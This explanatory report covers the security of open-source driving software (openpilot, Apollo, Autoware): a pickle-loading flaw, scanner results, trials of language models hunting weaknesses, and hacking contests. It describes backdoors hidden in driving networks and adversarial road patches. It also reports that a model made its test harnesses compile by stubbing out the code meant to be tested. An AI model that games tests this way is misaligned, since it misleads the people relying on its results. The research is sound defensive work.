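Reporting security problems has had varied results. CXSecurity's 2022 report, *Comma Openpilot Insecure Default Configuration*, describes an outside test of the device's permissions, core programs and remote access. The tester thought the product "seemed pretty solid" and sent a few suggestions to the developers, who made changes.

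*CVE-2026-12191*, a 2026 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in the program that runs the driving network in openpilot 0.11. The program loads data in Python's "pickle" format. A pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens it, so someone who can replace the file may be able to run their own code. According to the entry, the reporter contacted comma early and got no response.

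The danger is limited because an attacker needs local access to the device, and somebody who can already replace its files may not need another way in. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-12191* (2026), a copy of the record at Luxembourg's computer security centre, includes an assessment by the American cybersecurity agency CISA. The assessment lists no known exploitation and rates the flaw as unsuitable for automated attacks, but rates the possible technical impact as total. Even if an attack succeeded, the malicious code would be running on the main device, and its commands would still have to pass the panda.

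This is an ordinary code defect, and programmers know how to avoid it. They can store the data in a format that can't contain instructions, or check that nobody has changed the file before loading it.

### Weights that anyone can test and nobody can read

openpilot's driving network comes as two files in a standard format called ONNX, one for vision and one for the driving policy, according to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an outside description of the code. Besides using the weights to compute attacks, as Sato and colleagues did with an older version, outsiders can open the files and see how many layers the network has and how they connect.

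Reviewers can't read why the network steers as it does. A line of the panda's code might cap acceleration at a certain value, and a reviewer can judge whether that cap is sensible. A single weight can't be judged this way because its effect depends on a very large number of other weights. The network in Zhou and colleagues' study had 6,472 outputs, covering lane lines, other vehicles and the car's own movement.

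Changes to the network are also hard to review. The public repository shows which lines of the safety code somebody has edited, but when comma trains a new network, most of the numbers may change at once, and comparing the old and new files reveals almost nothing about how the car will behave. Reviewers have to test the new network on examples, which can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Even a 10-by-10 picture made of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, more than a million trillion trillion.

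An attacker could exploit this by hiding a backdoor in a network, a harmful response that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI 'Blind Spot' Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026) describes one such backdoor, VillainNet. It targets "super networks", which contain a huge number of smaller networks and switch between them to suit the task. The attacker corrupts one of the smaller networks, and the backdoor stays dormant until the system selects that network, perhaps because it has started to rain.

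In the researchers' experiments, the backdoor worked 99% of the time once active. Checking a super network for it would take 66 times as much computing, which they considered impractical. The university warns that the attack could affect any automated vehicle that uses AI and that hackers could hold passengers hostage, but the experiments it describes support a narrower claim about super networks. It reports no test on a car or on openpilot.

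A backdoor does not require a super network, though, and an attacker could spread a backdoor through a fork of openpilot. comma tells people who modify openpilot to "feel free to mess with models" as long as they leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone. A driver who installs a fork with a different network has no practical way to find out what else its makers trained it to do. The panda would limit the harm as it does with a road patch, stopping a violent swerve but not a steady drift out of the lane.

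Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models, which also have open weights, produce a written explanation along with the path they plan. The same network outputs both, so reviewers would have to test whether the explanation reflects what determines the path.

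## Scanning the code of Autoware, Apollo and openpilot

Programmers can automatically search the ordinary code around a neural network for mistakes, which nobody can do with the network's weights. Static analysis tools, or scanners, look for patterns that have caused security flaws in other software. Anyone can run them on an open-source stack, and two research teams published results in 2025. Both teams report hundreds of alerts, but an alert does not always point to a flaw that an attacker could use.

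### From an alert to a vulnerability

Many scanners look for a path from a source to a sink. A source is a place where the program takes in data, for example from a network message, a file or a setting. A sink is an operation that could do harm if an attacker chose the data, such as running a command or writing to memory. The scanner follows the data from source to sink and raises an alert if nothing on the way checks it or makes it safe.

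*Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Apollo code that deletes a folder of test scenarios. The code reads the location of the user's home folder from an operating system setting (the source). It adds the name of the scenario set, puts the result after a delete command, and tells the operating system to run the whole line (the sink). If the text contained a second command, the computer might run that too.

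This alert is a vulnerability only if an attacker can control the source, which looks difficult here. A person who can change the home-folder setting can probably run commands on the computer already. Apollo also checks that the folder exists before deleting it, which would stop most hostile text. The name of the scenario set would be more worrying if it came from a web page or a network message, but the lines in the paper don't show where it comes from.

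Some alerts point to real mistakes that have little to do with security. For example, another piece of Apollo code, which counts laps, subtracts the required number from the number driven and is supposed to report zero if the result is negative. But the result is an unsigned number, which can't be negative, so on a 64-bit computer two laps minus three comes to about 18 quintillion. The bug needs fixing, but it's hard to see how an attacker would use it to crash a car.

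No scanner can avoid errors entirely, because Rice's theorem rules out a program that can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it contains a given kind of flaw. Scanners therefore flag some harmless code and miss some flaws.

Running the code is a more convincing test than scanning it. Sahoo, Mukwaya and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Virtualized Security Framework for CAVs*, scanned Autoware with Flawfinder, which flagged places where the code copies data without checking its size. They then attacked a small program representing a module that joins the point clouds from several LiDARs. Sending it too much data overwrote neighbouring memory and crashed the program. This shows what such a weakness can do, but not that Autoware itself would crash, because the program was only a stand-in.

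### Twenty releases under CodeQL

Cheng and colleagues used CodeQL, a GitHub analysis tool that turns a project into a database recording how the code is structured and how data moves through it. Analysts then query this database. For C++, the main language of both Apollo and Autoware, CodeQL creates the database while the project compiles.

The researchers therefore had to build every old release from scratch using the projects' published build scripts. They replaced dead download links and sometimes had to reverse-engineer libraries that nobody maintained any more.

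The researchers scanned eight releases of Autoware, seven of Apollo and five of AirSim, a Microsoft simulator for testing automated vehicles and drones. AirSim doesn't drive on the road, so its results matter less here. The researchers ran 37 queries, each for a different type of weakness, and found 12 of those types. Integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, accounted for 59.6% of the alerts, and improper input validation for 16.1%.

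These percentages mostly describe Apollo. Adding up the study's averages for each directory gives about 200 alerts per Apollo release, compared with about 10 for Autoware and 8 for AirSim. The researchers also summed the alerts across all releases, so a line that CodeQL flagged in seven Apollo releases counts seven times.

About a third of Apollo's alerts were in rtklib, a third-party library for satellite positioning, although the researchers had meant to exclude third-party code. More than half of the rest were in sensor drivers, which process data from outside the computer. Hong and colleagues had argued that an attacker could plausibly break into Apollo through these drivers, so they would be a sensible place to start checking the alerts by hand.

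Two of the researchers independently checked a sample of the alerts, and their judgements agreed closely (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But the paper doesn't give the share of alerts that turned out to be false.

### How a number that is too large passes a check

One of the Autoware alerts concerned code that handles a rectangular region of an image. If the region sticks out beyond the right edge of the image, the code is supposed to trim it:

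if left edge + region width > image width, then region width = image width − left edge

Suppose the image is 1,920 pixels wide and the 200-pixel-wide region starts at pixel 1,800. The starting position plus the width is 2,000, which is more than 1,920, so the code trims the region's width to 120 pixels.

If the computer stores these values as unsigned 32-bit numbers, the highest possible value is 4,294,967,295, and adding one more takes it back to zero. Suppose the region's width is 4,294,967,000. Adding 1,800 should give 4,294,968,800, but the computer gets 1,504. That is less than 1,920, so the region passes the check despite being over four billion pixels wide. Code that then used the region might read or write far outside the memory that holds the image.

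A safer version compares the region's width with the space left in the image. Since 4,294,967,000 is more than 120, the code would trim the region correctly. It would also need to check that the left edge lies inside the image, because otherwise the subtraction that gives the remaining space could wrap round too.

Cheng and colleagues point out that the same mistake caused a flaw in the reference code for SHA-3, a widely used cryptographic standard. *CVE-2022-37454* (2022), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 because attackers could use it to run their own code.

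The comparison shows that the pattern can be dangerous, but cryptographic software often processes data from untrusted sources, while someone attacking Autoware would first have to get an extremely wide region into the system. A normal image would not produce one. If the region came from another module, the attacker would need to control that module or have access to the vehicle's internal messages. The researchers did not show that anyone could do this.

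A scanner's severity ratings don't take into account what the flagged code does. CodeQL's documentation pages *Signed overflow check* and *Bad check for overflow of integer addition* describe two rules for finding faulty overflow checks. Both rules have a fixed security severity of 8.1, so an alert in the braking code would get the same rating as one in a lap counter.

### Alerts that outlast releases

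Cheng and colleagues found that alerts usually persisted for more than six months. The three Autoware releases from late August to October 2023 each had nine alerts, and version 1.0, released in February 2024, had eleven. AirSim's count stayed at eight for 15 months. Apollo's alerts changed after about a year, when version 9.0.0 had significantly more at CodeQL's highest level than the releases just before it.

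The evidence that alerts persist across releases is good, but the estimates of how long they last are rough. A total can stay at nine when developers fix one problem and add another. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the same files across releases, though code that moves between files is hard to follow. They also covered less than ten months of Autoware's history, so they couldn't have seen an alert there last longer. AirSim's developers had not responded to anyone for over six months, which makes its unchanged count less surprising.

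Six months is also not especially long. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of open-source JavaScript projects in which vulnerabilities lasted 511 days on average, and many of the OpenBSD flaws in Ozment and Schechter's study lasted even longer. But those studies followed vulnerabilities, while some of the CodeQL alerts may have persisted because developers judged them harmless.

Problems in outside libraries were easier to fix. In Apollo 9.0.0, alerts in libraries added during the build fell by 62, and Autoware's library alerts also fell. The developers of both projects had probably switched to newer versions of the libraries, so they didn't have to write the fixes themselves.

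### Six reports to the developers

The researchers then picked alerts that appeared often and seemed most likely to be real. They checked that the problems were still in the latest code, grouped similar ones and filed six reports, two with Autoware and four with Apollo.

Autoware's developers acknowledged and fixed both of their integer overflows, which were of the kind described above, within a month. Cheng and colleagues do not report a fix or a reply from Apollo. A different scanner still flagged possible command injections in Apollo in September 2025, although that doesn't show whether any were in the code for deleting scenarios.

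Six reports are too few to show that Autoware responds to security reports and Apollo ignores them. A project that fixed only a quarter of all reports would still fix two out of two about 6% of the time, and one that fixed half would leave four in a row unfixed equally often. The two Autoware reports were also about the same kind of mistake, so one interested developer could account for both fixes.

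Cheng and colleagues think the Autoware report that led to a fix may have succeeded partly because it explained the overflow in detail and linked it to known vulnerabilities. The lack of a response from Apollo's developers could mean that nobody read the reports, that somebody judged them unimportant, or that Baidu dealt with them in its internal code.

The paper's abstract goes further, describing "a direct link" between the severity of the weaknesses and their effects on driving performance. The researchers did not measure driving performance but treated the developers' response as a sign that the problems mattered. Only one of the projects is known to have responded. The two fixes do show that a free scanner can find mistakes that Autoware's developers had missed but considered worth fixing.

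### Why the totals do not rank the projects

*Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) scanned the code of Apollo, openpilot and Autoware Core, which is only part of Autoware. The team used Flawfinder for C and C++, Bandit for Python, and Semgrep for several languages. They also checked the outside libraries these programs use, which are part of the software supply chain, against lists of known vulnerabilities.

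| | Apollo | openpilot | Autoware Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ files analysed | 1,957 | 432 | 605 |
| Python files analysed | 314 | 481 | 25 |
| Flawfinder alerts (C and C++) | 604 | 310 | 26 |
| Bandit alerts (Python) | 121 | 1,179 | 9 |
| Semgrep code findings | 71 | 57 | 7 |
| Semgrep library issues | 91 | 1 | 0 |
| Libraries that Semgrep checked | 1,515 | 314 | 0 |

The original table lists 1,179 vulnerable Python files in openpilot, which is impossible because the team analysed only 481. For all three projects, the figure equals the number of Python alerts, so the column almost certainly counts alerts rather than files.

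Apollo has the most Semgrep code findings, but it is also the largest of the three projects. Apollo has about 31 findings per thousand C, C++ and Python files, compared with 62 for openpilot and 11 for Autoware Core. Neither ranking is very informative, because a file can hold ten lines or several thousand, and the figures don't show which files affect steering or braking.

The choice of scanner makes an even bigger difference. Flawfinder and Bandit together raised 1,489 alerts on openpilot, about 26 times as many as Semgrep. Most of the excess comes from one category, poor handling of unexpected conditions. Bandit puts every use of Python's "assert" statement in this category. Programmers routinely use "assert" in tests, so many of the alerts may concern test code that never runs in a car.

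Scanners also differ in which weaknesses they report most often. Integer overflow made up most of CodeQL's alerts but wasn't among Semgrep's ten most frequent types. Semgrep's most frequent type was command injection, followed by a weakness that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Each tool finds only what its rules describe, so which weakness appears most common depends partly on who wrote the rules.

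Autoware Core's score of zero for library issues is the most misleading figure, since Semgrep found no libraries there to check. A second pair of tools, Microsoft's sbom-tool and the vulnerability scanner Grype, also reported no problems, but Haque and colleagues don't say how many of Autoware Core's libraries those tools identified. CodeQL's Autoware alerts were also in modules outside Core, mainly in a separate repository called Autoware Universe. The zero score is therefore very weak evidence about a vehicle that runs the full stack.

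The finding that Apollo depends on many outdated libraries is better supported, because two separate tools produced similar results. Semgrep reported 91 library issues, rating 15 as critical and 37 as high, and Grype found known vulnerabilities in 84 of 1,532 components.

Still, the danger to a moving car is unclear. All the critical and high-severity examples the team lists from Grype are JavaScript packages, which developers mostly use for web pages and their build tools. They may belong to Dreamview, Apollo's display and control interface, rather than to the driving software. The list's seven entries also cover only three different vulnerabilities, because Apollo includes several versions of the same packages.

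Semgrep marked some of the vulnerable libraries as "reachable", meaning that Apollo's code actively uses them, and others as unreachable. Developers could fix the reachable ones first. The repairs are easy because newer versions of the libraries already exist, though someone would still have to check that Apollo works with them.

### What vulnerability records leave out

A company checking its driving software for known flaws would probably start with the CVE list, an international catalogue that numbers each reported vulnerability. Of the three stacks, only openpilot has a CVE record that is easy to find. It concerns the unsafe loading of "pickle" files described earlier.

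That record shows how little checking an entry may involve. VulDB, a vulnerability database, issued the number and rated the flaw 8.5 out of 10. NVD, the US government's database, has marked it as not a priority for further analysis. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-12191 (GCVE-0-2026-12191)* (2026) also gives an automated estimate of 0.14% for the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw in the near future. The rating can be high while this estimate is low because the rating mostly describes the damage a successful attack would do.

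By September 2025, nine months before the CVE record appeared, Semgrep had raised nine alerts about this general kind of unsafe loading in openpilot. Haque and colleagues don't list the flagged lines, so it's unclear whether the later flaw was among them. If it was, anyone with the scanner could have found it, but only by picking it out from dozens of other alerts.

A record can also be wrong or irrelevant. Intruder lists a serious flaw in "Apollo", but this is an unrelated program by a developer called abreen. Another record describes unauthorised access to ROS 2, the middleware that Autoware uses. Several outside parties dispute it, and Freexian's *CVE-2024-29440*, an entry in a Linux security tracker, calls it a "bogus report" without any details.

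Other records describe specific problems worth looking for in driving software. *CVE-2026-26011* (2026) concerns Nav2, a robot navigation framework that also runs on ROS 2. A single malformed position message could make Nav2 write outside its allotted memory. The only check against this was an assert statement, which the compiler removes from the finished program. An alert about this assert statement would have been useful, although most such alerts are noise.

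The small number of records for Autoware and Apollo is weak evidence that their code is secure. Developers can fix a flaw without requesting a CVE number, and Cheng and colleagues mention no CVE number for the overflows that Autoware repaired. A project will also have few records if few people examine its security.

How a project receives reports affects what reaches the catalogue. comma takes reports by email, whereas Cheng and colleagues filed theirs with Autoware and Apollo as public GitHub issues. Neither scanning study describes a private route for those two projects. Such arrangements are rare in general, with only 7% of the most popular GitHub projects having a security policy, according to research that Cheng and colleagues cite.

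Cheng and colleagues also published their full scan results online, including the Apollo alerts for which they report no fix. This saves an attacker some work, though anyone willing to build Apollo could run the same queries.

Missing vulnerability records cause a more practical problem for companies with old copies of an open stack. Tools such as Grype compare a list of components with published vulnerability records. They can find an outdated JavaScript package in Apollo because someone has recorded its flaws. But if Autoware's developers fix an overflow without publishing a record, a company that still uses the old code gets no warning from these tools. Its engineers would have to notice the fix in Autoware's public change history.

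## Language models searching Autoware for weaknesses

Scanners report only the mistakes that someone has written a rule for. A language model can read a function and suggest what might go wrong without needing such a rule. *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026) tested whether this helps with Autoware, using two small models that run on one desktop graphics card. The models reported many weaknesses that the scanners missed, but the researchers couldn't confirm any of the models' findings by running the code.

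### A steering value that passes both limits

The researchers first listed 18 kinds of weakness that matter in a driving stack, drawing mainly on 372 public vulnerability records. Eleven are ordinary weaknesses with worse consequences in a vehicle, such as copying more data into a fixed-size buffer than it can hold. The other seven are specific to driving, such as acting on an old sensor reading.

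Their main example is a missing check for NaN, the "not a number" value that makes every greater-than or less-than comparison false. A program steers towards a target and limits the result:

error = target position − reported position

steering = factor × error

if steering > limit, then steering = limit

if steering < −limit, then steering = −limit

If the factor is 0.1, the limit is 0.5 and the error is 8 metres, the steering value comes to 0.8 and the program cuts it to 0.5. But if the reported position is NaN, which ROS 2 allows in this kind of message, the steering value is also NaN, because arithmetic with NaN gives NaN. NaN is neither greater than 0.5 nor less than −0.5, so it passes both checks and the program sends it to the steering.

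A scanner may miss the problem because every line is valid and the code does check its limits. Recognising the danger requires knowing how NaN behaves, that the message can contain it, and that the result controls the steering. The same omission would hardly matter in a program that only writes a log.

A rule could cover this case, but it would have to be designed for ROS 2. The researchers found that CodeQL lost track of data when ROS 2 passed a message to a program. Until they allowed for this, their rules returned no results, even though Autoware has more than 1,200 functions that receive messages.

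For six of the 18 kinds, they thought no rule could reliably separate safe code from unsafe code. For example, one function might return an angle in degrees while another expects radians. Each function is correct on its own, and the line of code that connects them looks normal.

The study assumes an attacker who can already send messages inside the vehicle's ROS 2 network, change settings or supply files such as maps. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-26011 Detail*, a message containing extreme uncertainty values triggers the memory flaw in Nav2, which also runs on ROS 2. An attacker on the same network could send that message without logging in.

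### Forty-six weak locations

Autoware's C++ code contains 4,673 functions, and a keyword search picked out 1,106 that might affect how the vehicle moves. The researchers tested 161 functions. They sampled 120 from the 1,106 and added 41 because Autoware's developers had later fixed something in them.

The researchers checked the models' answers against those later fixes. They took one version of Autoware, went through 7,561 later changes, and treated the lines that a fix replaced as a weak location. This gave 61 locations, or 46 after they merged close neighbours. In 17 of the 61, the fix added a recognisable safety check. The other 44 are less certain, and some may be ordinary bugs that no attacker could use.

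The two models were Codestral 22B, which the French company Mistral released in 2024 for programming, and gpt-oss 20B, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Each model examined the functions under four conditions:

- a plain request to find weaknesses
- the same request with the list of 18 kinds (the taxonomy)
- the taxonomy plus up to six similar vulnerability records
- all of this in three steps, in which the model judged whether the function could affect the vehicle's motion, traced data from outside, and then named the weakness

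An alert counted as a hit if it was within ten lines of a known weak location. The researchers ran four scanners on the same code and wrote extra driving-specific rules for CodeQL and Semgrep. The table converts the researchers' percentages into numbers of locations.

| Tool | Alerts | Locations found (of 46) | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral, plain request | 259 | 32 | 15 |
| Codestral, taxonomy | 351 | 35 | 18 |
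| Codestral, taxonomy and records | 332 | 30 | 16 |
| Codestral, three steps | 237 | 31 | 14 |
| gpt-oss, plain request | 89 | 10 | 3 |
| gpt-oss, taxonomy | 97 | 20 | 6 |
| gpt-oss, taxonomy and records | 101 | 15 | 7 |
| gpt-oss, three steps | 135 | 17 | 7 |
| cppcheck | 1,301 | 1 | 2 |
| CodeQL, driving rules | 692 | 0 | 3 |
| CodeQL, standard security rules | 111 | 0 | 0 |
| Semgrep, driving rules | 131 | 0 | 0 |
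| Clang Static Analyzer | 65 | 0 | 0 |

The models therefore found between 22% and 76% of the locations, while the scanners found one between them.

### How many hits come from luck

A tool that raises enough alerts will hit some weak locations by chance. Suppose a function has 60 lines and a weak line near the middle. An alert counts as a hit if it falls within ten lines of the weak line, a range of 21 lines. One alert placed at random would be a hit 35% of the time, and at least one of three random alerts would be a hit 73% of the time.

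To correct for this, the researchers kept the number of alerts each tool raised in each file but moved the alerts to random lines within the functions the tool had flagged. They repeated this 2,000 times, and the last column of the table shows the average number of hits. Codestral's best result was 35 locations, but the same number of alerts in random places would have hit about 18, so roughly half of the 76% could be luck. The rest is hard to explain by luck, because none of the 2,000 random arrangements did as well as the model in any of the eight conditions.

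This comparison also shows that the taxonomy barely helped Codestral. With it, the model found three more locations than with a plain request, but it also raised 92 more alerts, enough to match about three more locations by chance. The taxonomy did seem to help gpt-oss, which found 20 locations instead of 10 with only eight more alerts. The researchers ran each condition once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs.

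The taxonomy was more useful for sorting the alerts. Codestral assigned 82% of its findings to one of the 18 kinds when it had the list and, unsurprisingly, none without it. These labels could help a developer decide which findings to check first. Adding past vulnerability records reduced the number of locations that both models found.

The scanners' results look worse than they should. Only 77 of their 2,300 alerts were in the 161 tested functions, so most of cppcheck's 1,301 alerts were on code that the models did not examine. If Autoware's developers already use similar scanners, they may have removed the flaws that scanners find easily, leaving harder ones for the answer key. Still, the scanners found only one of the 46 locations, even with rules written for driving software.

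### What the answer key cannot show

About 51 of Codestral's 351 alerts in its best condition were close to a known weak location. The other 300 or so could be undiscovered weaknesses or false alarms, and nobody has checked them. At the same rate, the 1,106 functions that might affect the vehicle's motion would produce about 2,400 alerts. The true number might be lower, because the test included extra functions with known problems.

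A model might also find real flaws that developers never fix. *PROBE* (2026) tested ten frontier models against bugs that maintainers later repaired, and its subtitle is "Frontier Coding Agents Find Different Bugs Than Maintainers Fix". If that holds for Autoware, a useful model could score badly on the 46 locations.

The models might also have learned about some of the weaknesses in training, because Autoware's fixes are public. Whether they could have depends on the age of the code. Both models were already available when the researchers downloaded Autoware for a companion study in February 2026. If they used an equally recent version for LLMSec-AV, any fixes to that code came too late for either model to have learned them. If they used an older version, the models could have seen some of the fixes. In either case, the models could have learned Autoware's original code.

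### Tests that did not compile

Haque and colleagues also tried to confirm the models' findings by running the code. For each of the 187 findings they submitted, a model wrote a small test program, called a harness, to feed hostile values such as NaN and infinity into the suspect function. A fuzzer would then vary the input for 15 minutes while other tools checked for memory errors and similar faults.

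Of the 187 harnesses, 173 did not compile. Half of these used data types they had not declared, and many others called functions incorrectly or referred to parts of Autoware that don't exist. One harness compiled too late to run, and the remaining 13 ran for the full 15 minutes without a fault.

The experiment therefore confirmed none of the 187 findings, but disproved very few. Even a working harness might have missed the steering example. NaN is a legal value and causes no memory error, so the program would have sent it to the steering without triggering an alarm. PlanFuzz solved the same problem for planning errors by defining what the car should do.

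In the companion study, published in August 2026, Haque and colleagues had tried this kind of testing on a much larger scale. They scored 2,749 conditions in Autoware's code by how likely they were to affect safety, for example by whether they used outside data or controlled movement. They then targeted the 740 highest-scoring conditions.

The same two models each wrote two sets of test files for every site, one when given the surrounding code and an explanation of the problem, and one without either. A simple template produced a fifth set for comparison. This made 3,700 sets in total, of which the models wrote 2,960.

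At first, 701 of the models' harnesses (24%) compiled. Missing or wrongly located files, rather than anything to do with the suspected weakness, caused 80% of the failures. When gpt-oss had the surrounding code, 64% of its harnesses compiled at the first attempt, compared with 24% when it didn't.

The researchers then gave the models the compiler's error messages and let them retry up to three times. With context, gpt-oss eventually got all 740 of its harnesses to compile, but often by replacing parts of Autoware with simple stand-ins called stubs. For example, if the model couldn't locate a message type that a harness needed, it wrote its own version. The harness then compiled, but the test no longer ran the code it was meant to check.

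Of the 652 harnesses that reached the fuzzer, 37 crashed, all in stand-in code. One crash that seemed to affect Autoware's velocity smoother came from a helper function the model had written itself, which tried to read past the end of a list. The other 615 harnesses are weak evidence that Autoware is sound, because most of them also tested stand-ins and each ran for only a minute.

*AnyPoC* (2026) warns that AI agents tend to produce tests that look convincing but don't work. Its system checks the facts in a bug report, writes and runs a test, and runs the test again independently. Starting from more than 2,000 unreliable reports on other software, it found 121 new bugs. Developers confirmed 108 and fixed 92.

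### Few checks for old data

The August study's count of Autoware's validation checks may be more useful than its failed tests. Of the 2,274 checks the researchers counted, six were for invalid numbers and only 22 were for stale or late data.

A program that keeps using the last message it received can't distinguish unchanged conditions from a sender that has stopped working. At 72 km/h, a car whose position data is one second old is 20 metres past the position the software is using. An attacker could cause this error by delaying or blocking messages, without forging any.

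Twenty-two checks is a low count for software with 248 places where a program subscribes to messages. But one check can protect several programs, and the researchers classified the checks automatically, so they may have missed some. A reviewer can use the count to decide where to look first, but not to conclude that any particular input is unprotected.

### Stronger models on drone software

Both studies used models far weaker than the best of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a similar test of a frontier model on Autoware, Apollo or openpilot. The closest comparison is *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to search two open-source drone autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, for weaknesses. GPT-5.4 was no longer OpenAI's best model by late 2026.

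The model listed 428 possible flaws. The researchers' system dropped 235 that it couldn't test without special hardware and tested the other 193 in a flight simulator. Another model compared each flight log with the predicted fault and flagged 147 as likely flaws. Two experts on the team rejected 40 of these and found two duplicates, which left 105.

More than half of the 105 flaws involved poor handling of input. Some commands accepted NaN or a negative number as the radius of a circular flight boundary, which could weaken a no-fly zone. Other flaws came from modules that had conflicting information about what the drone was doing. In PX4, for example, an operator could pause a mission and see the drone switch to "hold" while it kept flying to its next waypoint.

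The tests worked much better than those for Autoware. In a sample of 50 proposed flaws, the model wrote a valid test for 46 within three attempts. GPT-5.4 is a stronger model, but its task was also easier because Liang and colleagues had built a test program that started the simulator and handled the messages. The model only had to write a short list of commands for the drone.

Something similar should be possible for Autoware, which also runs in simulators. Haque and colleagues recommend testing a running ROS 2 system by sending it messages, instead of testing one function at a time in isolation.

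GPT-5.4 also had trouble finding the relevant code on its own. In a small preliminary test, it found a known PX4 flaw in all three attempts when given the right excerpts. When given the full source files, it missed the flaw every time and reported simpler problems such as integer overflows. The researchers therefore used CodeQL to collect the code that each drone command could affect. In a comparison on selected commands, this raised the number of suspected flaws from 17 to 28 in PX4 but only from 22 to 23 in ArduPilot.

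The difference probably arose because PX4's modules publish messages for other modules to pick up, which makes it hard to follow data from one file to the next. Autoware's modules communicate the same way, so this preparation would probably help with Autoware too. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) likewise found that agents work best in a structured, multi-step process.

Liang and colleagues do not report that the developers of PX4 or ArduPilot confirmed or fixed any of the flaws in their drone software. Many of the examples start with a command from the drone's operator, so an attacker would first need access to the control link.

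### Whether cheaper searching helps attackers or maintainers

Attackers can now use much the same tools as maintainers. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what AI agents had achieved on real software. By late 2026, agents could find and prove flaws without human help, and the best systems were right about as often as an expert. In one case, 94.5% of the reports from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that anyone can download, were correct.

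Keeping the best models private delays attackers only briefly. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, but GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, came out four months later. In a test on browser flaws, GLM 5.3 produced a complete attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Across twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models were about eight months behind.

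An attacker can stop at the first alert that reveals an exploitable weakness, while maintainers have to consider every alert. At one hour each, reviewing the estimated 2,400 alerts for Autoware would take one engineer about 60 weeks.

An hour per report may be too low an estimate. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, puts the work at hours to days per report in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). He stopped paying rewards for bug reports in February 2026 after a flood of invented ones. The reports have since become much better, but better reports take longer to assess, several people often send the same one, and few include a fix.

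Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports that outsiders sent in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of those sent in smaller, carefully selected batches. The reporting programs covered different software and flaws, so selection may not explain the whole gap. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a selective pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

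Vulnerability records that software makers published about their own products rose 2.8-fold in 2026, compared with 1.6-fold for records from outside organisations. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that code owners have gained the most so far from using AI to search for flaws, although few records name the tool used. The typical time from report to fix has not changed.

Attacks have not clearly become faster either. The usual delay between a flaw's publication and the first listed attack stayed at two to five days from 2022 to 2026. The 2026 data only cover flaws published by mid-July, so they can't show what happened in the autumn. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to take over a university server through a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, for which no fix was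 available. Like driving stacks, MONAI Label is specialised open-source software, so having few users may not protect a project.

AI also makes it more likely that a public fix will reveal the flaw it repairs. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which makes keeping the details secret until a fix is ready less useful. Mythos Preview has used public fixes to write attacks on browsers within hours.

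The public changes to Autoware used in LLMSec-AV's answer key point to 61 possible weaknesses. An attacker could use the same changes to find them in a vehicle that still runs the older version. Many of the weaknesses may be harmless, and the attacker would need a way into the vehicle's network, but the search would take little effort.

Making weaknesses easier to find therefore probably helps Autoware's maintainers if they run the search tools themselves and have time to act on the results, but it probably hurts companies that run old copies of the software.

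AI agents also weaken one argument for publishing the code. In Anderson's model, openness helps when outsiders add enough testing, but a company can now pay for extensive testing by AI agents while keeping its source private. Keeping the source private would be less of an advantage if agents became as good at searching compiled programs as they are at reading source code.

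## The AutoDriving contest and the shared test platform PASS

A company can also attract outside testers by holding a contest. Baidu Security held the first AutoDriving CTF ("capture the flag"), in which teams solve security puzzles for points, on 26 September 2020. Murray reported for UC Irvine that 24 teams competed for 24 hours and that the university's own team secured its win in the final hour. The team included Junjie Shen, Takami Sato and Ziwen Wan, who also worked on the lane-keeping and planning attacks covered earlier.

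By 2021 the contest had moved to DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, and UC Irvine was helping to run it. That year's contest was held online because of the pandemic. More than 100 teams took part and 93 earned a valid score, according to *Auto Driving CTF*, number6's announcement of the 2022 edition on DEF CON's forum.

The AutoDriving contest seems to have mainly trained people who may later find flaws in driving stacks, rather than directly improving a stack by finding flaws that its developers then repaired.

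### Road graffiti and doctored laser scans

In most of the challenges, a team submits an image or a short program, the organisers run it with driving software in a simulator, and the team gets back a verdict and a video. In the simulator challenges, teams score by making the car crash or break a traffic rule, so misleading one neural network may not be enough.

Dark Tangent posted the organisers' plan for the 2021 contest in *AutoDriving CTF at DEF CON 29*. In the lane challenge, a car on a straight road steers by the lane lines that a neural network detects. The team designs a pattern for a set area of the road surface. The pattern has to bend the detected lines in the same direction in image after image, or the car only zigzags within its lane. The organisers could make the task harder by requiring more misleading images or by withholding details of the network.

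This is close to the road patch that Sato and colleagues computed for openpilot, but teams could try much simpler methods. *Team Cacti places fifth at Baidu Autodriving Capture the Flag competition* (Capozziello, 2021) mentions techniques ranging from redrawing the lane lines to computing an adversarial patch.

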